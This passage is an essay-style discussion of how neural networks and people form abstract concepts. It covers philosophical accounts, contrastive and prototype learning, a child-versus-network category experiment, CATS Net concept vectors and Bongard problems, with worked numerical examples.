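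Ayn Rand, the novelist and philosopher, described abstraction as leaving out measurements. A child who compares a match, a pencil and a stick notices that all three have a length, though the lengths differ. Something must have some length to fit the concept, but it can be any length. Rand also said that people notice similarity against a contrast, as when two tables seem alike next to a chair. The two-number cat and dog network leaves out a measurement in a similar sense, because its choice depends only on y − x, whatever the value of x + y.

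The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposes that people compare two things by lining up their parts one to one, so that parts with the same role correspond. Someone who compares a car towing a boat with a lorry towing a caravan matches the car with the lorry and the boat with the caravan, which makes the shared relation, towing, easier to notice. Her theory predicts that people will learn more from pairs that line up well.

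In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) tested this prediction on 24 children aged 5 to 7. Each child learned six invented categories, such as "modis", which differed from other objects in shape, size or surface pattern. For each category, the child saw six pairs of objects for six seconds each. For some pairs, the experimenter said that both objects were modis, or that only one was. For the others, she said only "Look at these!" The child then had to pick out the modis from 12 new objects, six of which were modis.

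In the well-aligned pairs, two modis differed only in colour, and a modi differed from a non-modi only in the feature that defined the category. In the poorly aligned pairs, two modis shared a colour as well as the defining feature, and a modi differed from a non-modi in several ways. The children averaged 94% with well-aligned pairs and 74% with poorly aligned ones. Naming three or six pairs instead of one made no reliable difference.

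These results fit Gentner's theory, but they don't test its main claim, because none of the categories depended on a relation between parts. The score, as the paper describes it, counts only how many of the six modis a child found, so a child who picked all 12 objects would score 100%.

### The circularity objection

Kant's observer can notice that all three trees have trunks only by recognizing three different-looking things as trunks, which seems to require already having the concept of a trunk. Edmund Husserl generalized this objection in his *Logical Investigations* (1900–01), and Lopes (2023) applies it to image networks in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*

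Suppose a learner sees a red square, a red triangle and a green triangle. The red triangle resembles the square in colour and the green triangle in shape. If the learner records each object as two numbers, one for redness and one for triangularity, the three are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the red triangle is exactly 1 away from each of the others. Similarity alone therefore gives the learner no reason to group the objects by colour rather than by shape. To form the category of red things, the learner has to compare the objects by colour, which seems to require already having the concept of colour. If the learner got that concept from earlier similarities, the same problem arises for those, and so on without end.

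In *Mental Acts* (1957), the philosopher Peter Geach added cases where there seems to be no feature to single out. A red glass doesn't have a feature of being coloured that is separate from its redness, so nobody could attend to the colour and ignore the red. The concept "not" is even harder to explain this way, because its cases share no visible feature.

### Buckner's reply

Buckner argues that the early accounts lacked a mechanism for leaving things out, and that image networks provide one. A convolutional network contains filters, small sets of weights that it applies at every position in a picture. A filter for vertical edges responds strongly wherever there is one. A pooling unit then takes the responses from neighbouring positions and passes on only the largest. If the responses at four neighbouring positions are 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the unit outputs 0.9. If the edge moves slightly and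 the responses become 0.1, 0, 0 and 0.9, the unit still outputs 0.9. The next layer therefore receives a signal that there is an edge, but not its exact position.

After many rounds of filtering and pooling, a network can represent a cat photographed from the front as closer to a cat photographed from behind than to a dog photographed from the front, even though the two front views have more similar pixels. Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction. For a given set of classification tasks, one representation is more abstract than another if it tolerates more of the variation that a system must overcome to do those tasks. On this view, Locke's general triangle is a region of representation space rather than a picture. Each particular triangle is a point in that region, so the region covers triangles of every size and angle without having a particular size or angle itself.

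Buckner also describes a way to produce suitable examples of a category, which Berkeley and Hume needed. A network can run similar transformations in reverse to generate pictures of chairs from many angles. Because pooling discards some information, the generating network needs extra training or assumptions to fill the gaps.

The argument doesn't depend on pooling. Vision transformers classify photographs very well without it, and Buckner accepts that other mechanisms could play the same role. The deepest layers also seem to separate variation from the category instead of leaving it out, which is closer to Rand's account than to subtraction. Buckner cites a study by Hong and colleagues which found that details such as an object's position and size are *easier* to recover from these layers than from earlier ones. Neural collapse does delete such details, but mainly for the training examples.

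### Does the regress start again?

Lopes accepts Buckner's description of these networks and argues that it makes them vulnerable to Husserl's objection. Pooling summarizes similar features, the next layer summarizes similar summaries, and no layer goes beyond similarity. The network can therefore acquire a triangle-like representation, but not the concept of a triangle, which has to be exactly the same in every thought that contains it. Otherwise nobody could validly reason from "all triangles have three sides" and "this is a triangle" to "this has three sides".

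The regress seems avoidable, because a network doesn't have to represent a respect of comparison in order to use one. Let a very simple network score each object as a × redness + b × triangularity, with a and b both starting at 0, so that every object has a probability of one half. Someone labels the red square and the red triangle "blick" and the green triangle "not blick". Each object pushes the weights by its own coordinates times the error, which is +0.5 for a blick and −0.5 for a non-blick. The total push is

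0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1) − 0.5 × (0, 1) = (1, 0)

After one step, all the weight is on redness and none is on triangularity. If the labeller had applied "blick" to the two triangles instead, the total would have been (0, 1). The labels determined which feature the examples were compared on, and the network needed no earlier concept of red. It needed inputs that already separated redness from triangularity, but a deep network can learn such features from pixels by the same kind of correction. A camera produces those pixels without comparing anything.

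This answer concedes that the person who applied the labels already had the concept. So for networks trained on labels, the objection shows where the category came from, but it doesn't show that the network can't learn it. The objection is stronger against the claim that comparison alone is enough to form a concept, whether in children or networks. Buckner doesn't make that claim, since the networks he discusses learn from labels which variation to ignore.

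Accurate sorting doesn't meet Lopes's separate demand for exact sameness. To meet it, he proposes that statistical learning of the kind that networks do brings a person close to a category, and that this triggers a discrete symbol in a "language of thought", an inner code with its own grammar that can express "all", "not" and "the same". He gives no evidence that such a code exists, but he is right that a classifier's "triangle" output doesn't take part in any reasoning. Buckner does not argue that these networks have concepts in the sense that requires shared standards of correctness, and he leaves open whether they could learn properties such as number or logical validity.

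### What a contrastive loss compares

Contrastive training looks much more like Kant's procedure, because its loss explicitly compares examples. In SimCLR, a well-known method from 2020, a program makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping it and changing its colours. For one copy, a, with its partner a′, the loss is

loss = −ln [ e^(sim(a, a′)/τ) / the sum of e^(sim(a, k)/τ) over all other copies k ]

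Here sim is the cosine between two representations, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The sum includes a′. A batch of 100 photographs gives 200 copies, so the loss compares each copy with 199 others, only one of which counts as a match.

Suppose τ is 0.5 and a is a copy of a cat photograph. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 to its partner, 0.7 to a different cat and 0.1 to a truck. Dividing these by τ and exponentiating gives 4.95, 4.06 and 1.22, so the partner's share is 0.48 and the loss is 0.73. Training pulls the partner closer and pushes the others away in proportion to their shares, which are 0.40 for the other cat and 0.12 for the truck. It therefore pushes the other cat away more than three times as hard as it pushes the truck.

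This loss therefore brings together two versions of the same spruce picture, whereas Kant's observer compares a spruce with a willow. Networks trained this way still tend to place pictures of different cats near each other, probably because the cropped pictures contain similar ears and fur, and the same weights process all of them.

The choice of alterations determines the respect in which images are compared. If the program changes colours at random, the loss rewards the network for ignoring colour, which helps it to recognise cars but makes it harder to tell lemons from limes. The designers decide in advance which differences don't matter, so the method avoids the circle much as labels do. A contrastive loss that uses category labels can also pull the representations of different cats together, which is closer to comparing a spruce with a willow.

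### A new category from a few examples

People can often learn a category from one or two examples. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural Representational Geometry Underlies Few-Shot Concept Learning*, studied a simple way for a trained network to do something similar without changing its weights. The method averages the network's representations of a few pictures from each new category, then assigns any further picture to the category with the nearest average. This is the prototype rule, with the averages as prototypes.

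Suppose a network represents three zebras as (4, 0), (6, 2) and (5, 1), three okapis as (3, 5), (1, 3) and (2, 4), and a new zebra as (5, 3). If the rule uses only the first animal of each kind, the new zebra's squared distance is 10 from the zebra and 8 from the okapi, so the rule wrongly gives "okapi". The averages of all three animals are (5, 1) for zebras and (2, 4) for okapis. The squared distances to these are 4 and 10, so the rule now gives "zebra".

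Averaging works because the peculiarities of individual animals partly cancel. When the examples are independent, the expected squared distance between their average and the category's true centre is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so it is a fifth as large with five examples as with one.

Having many dimensions also helps. Suppose the typical distance from an animal to its category's centre equals the distance between the two centres. If all the scatter lies along the line between the centres and follows a bell curve, 31% of animals are closer to the wrong centre, even when the learner knows the centres exactly. If the same amount of scatter spreads evenly over 25 dimensions, the standard deviation along that line is a fifth as large, and the error falls to 0.6%. Sorscher and colleagues similarly found that the new categories were easier to learn when their examples varied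 in many directions.

Averaging the zebra examples is the part of network learning that most resembles abstraction, because the average keeps what the zebras share and the rest cancels. But earlier training determined what the coordinates respond to, so the method works only for categories that differ in ways that mattered in that training or happened to survive it. It would do badly on any sensible category that depends on a detail the network had learned to discard.

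### Teaching a network what the children learned

Qiu and Leong also trained a network, a ResNet-18, on the children's task. It turned each object in a pair into 512 numbers. One part of the loss rewarded correct labels, and a contrastive part pulled together the representations of two objects from the same category and pushed apart those of objects from different categories. They trained the network for 200 passes through the pairs and repeated the training from 20 random starts. The table gives the percentage correct when one pair or all six had labels.

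| Defining feature | Pairs | Children, 1 label | Network, 1 label | Children, 6 labels | Network, 6 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | well aligned | 100 | 53 | 96 | 80 |
| Shape | poorly aligned | 79 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Pattern | well aligned | 100 | 68 | 100 | 90 |
| Pattern | poorly aligned | 81 | 72 | 82 | 93 |
| Size | well aligned | 69 | 91 | 100 | 90 |
| Size | poorly aligned | 56 | 100 | 48 | 100 |

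Children did worst on size and did well on shape even with a single label, whereas the network was nearly perfect on size and worst on shape. Poor alignment lowered the children's scores by about 20 points on average, but the network did slightly better with poorly aligned pairs than with well-aligned ones (82% against 80%, averaged over all conditions). Alignment affected the network mainly on shape, where extra labels raised its score from 53% to 80% with well-aligned pairs and made no difference with poorly aligned ones.

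Poor alignment did not hurt the network on every feature, as it should have if the network worked by lining up the two objects in a pair. Qiu and Leong suggest that it relied on local details, which are informative whether or not the objects line up. Size may be an extreme case, because a network can estimate it from the number of pixels that differ from the background, without comparing any parts.

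The conditions for the children and the network were less equal than the researchers intended. On the pairs without labels, the children heard only "Look at these!", but the network still received a signal for whether the two objects belonged to the same category. The children had years of experience with objects, while the network seems to have started from nothing, since the paper leaves the effect of pretraining to future work. The children's figures are also noisy, because each comes from about eight children if they were spread evenly across the three label conditions. These problems are too small to explain the opposite ranking of shape and size, but the result is evidence about one small network, and the shape result may well change after pretraining.

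### A concept that one network can pass to another

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, tried to build the concept as a separate object. Their system, CATS Net, gives each category a vector of 20 numbers. A concept-abstraction module turns this vector into multipliers for each layer of a second module, which processes the picture. If the multipliers for a layer are −0.3, 1.2, −0.1 and −0.4 and the picture's representation at that layer is (1, 2, 3, 4), the result is (−0.3, 2.4, −0.3, −1.6). Given the "apple" vector, the system classifies a picture as showing an apple or not, and replacing that vector with the "boat" vector makes it check for a boat without any change to its weights.

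The category vectors start as random numbers. In training, half the pictures come with their own category's vector and the correct answer "yes", and the other half come with another category's vector and the answer "no". Training alternates between adjusting the weights with the vectors fixed and adjusting the vectors with the weights fixed. On 1,000 ImageNet categories, accuracy on new pictures ranged from 86% to 100%, compared with 50% for guessing.

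Learned vectors scored about 96%, and random vectors that were kept fixed scored about 94%. When the researchers cut both modules from three layers to one, learned vectors scored 95% and random ones 79%. A large enough network can therefore work with arbitrary codes for its categories, and the arrangement of the vectors matters mainly when the network is small.

One experiment tested whether a network could communicate a category to another network. A teacher network learned all 100 categories in the CIFAR-100 picture collection, and a student network learned 99 of them. A third network learned to translate the teacher's vectors into the student's, using the 99 categories they shared. The researchers then translated the teacher's vector for the missing category and gave it to the student, which used it to classify pictures as belonging to that category or not. Across 100 pairs, each with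 a different missing category, the students averaged 73%.

This is well above chance, but it doesn't show that a student received the particular category rather than a broader one. The collection has five kinds of fruit and vegetable, including apples. If half the test pictures showed apples and the rest came evenly from the other 99 categories, a student that answered "yes" to every fruit and vegetable would score 98%, because it would be right on all the apples and on 95 of the other 99 categories. A student could reach 73% with only a vague idea of the broader kind. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues replaced the learned vectors with vectors from word statistics, and the system averaged 75% on categories it had not trained on, so the teacher's vectors were about as useful as the word vectors.

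The withheld categories were not entirely new to the system either. Its image module uses features from a pretrained ResNet-50, and the standard version of that network was trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels, which include the Granny Smith apple. Much of the abstraction had therefore taken place before CATS Net began training. Individual networks also resemble people only weakly. The similarities among one network's concept vectors had an average correlation of 0.06 to 0.07 with those in a model of human odd-one-out judgments, and the correlation rose to 0.29 only after averaging over 30 networks.

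CATS Net represents each category with a small, separate vector that can work in another system. Ordinary accounts of concept formation by comparison assume such an object, but most classifiers lack one. An ordinary classifier's weight vector for "cat" comes close, but it is useful only to a network with matching representations. However, CATS Net's training never compares one apple with another. Each picture corrects the category's vector separately, through the error in a yes-or-no answer.

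### Rules, relations and revision

Networks keep what a category's members share and set aside much of what varies among them, as the comparison accounts say people do. It remains uncertain whether networks can choose for themselves which aspect of the examples to compare, compare relations as well as features, and change a concept on purpose.

Bongard problems directly test the ability to work out which property to compare. The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published 100 of them in 1967. Each has six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver must find the rule that separates them, such as triangles against four-sided shapes. The relevant property changes from one problem to the next.

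Once a solver has a list of candidate properties, twelve pictures are plenty of evidence for choosing among them. An irrelevant property that is present at random in half of all pictures would separate the two sides perfectly 2 × (1/2)¹² of the time, or about once in 2,000. Even with 200 such properties on the list, the chance that any of them fits by accident is about 9%. The difficulty is getting the right property onto the list, which is a practical form of Husserl's objection.

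Some problems also require relations. In one, each picture on the left has a triangle inside a circle, and each picture on the right has a circle inside a triangle. A representation that recorded only which shapes were present would give (1, 1) for all 12 pictures, so the two averages would be identical and the prototype rule could not separate the sides. The representation has to record which shape is inside which, the kind of structure Gentner's theory describes.

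Wüst and colleagues (2024), in *Bongard in Wonderland*, found that leading models that accept images and text solved fewer than half of Bongard's problems. Those models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. A high score today would also be hard to interpret, because the 100 problems and their solutions have been online for decades. New, similar problems would be a better test, especially ones that require finding a relation and cannot be solved from features alone.

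People can also change a concept deliberately. In 2006, astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. They had discovered other bodies like Pluto, but these examples didn't settle the definition, and astronomers argued about which properties should matter. An image classifier can't debate its categories this way, so someone has to relabel the pictures of Pluto and retrain it. Shea's *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* describes a basic deep network as trained to have a large set of input–output dispositions. It presents such a network as a good model of how people do some tasks automatically, but voting on a definition is a deliberate task.

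A language model is a harder case, because it can reason about the consequences of a new definition that a user puts in its prompt. But in the tests of definitions described in the section on outside audits, models often misapplied concepts they had defined correctly. To show that a model had revised a concept, a researcher would have to give it a new definition and check whether its sorting, examples and further inferences all changed to match.
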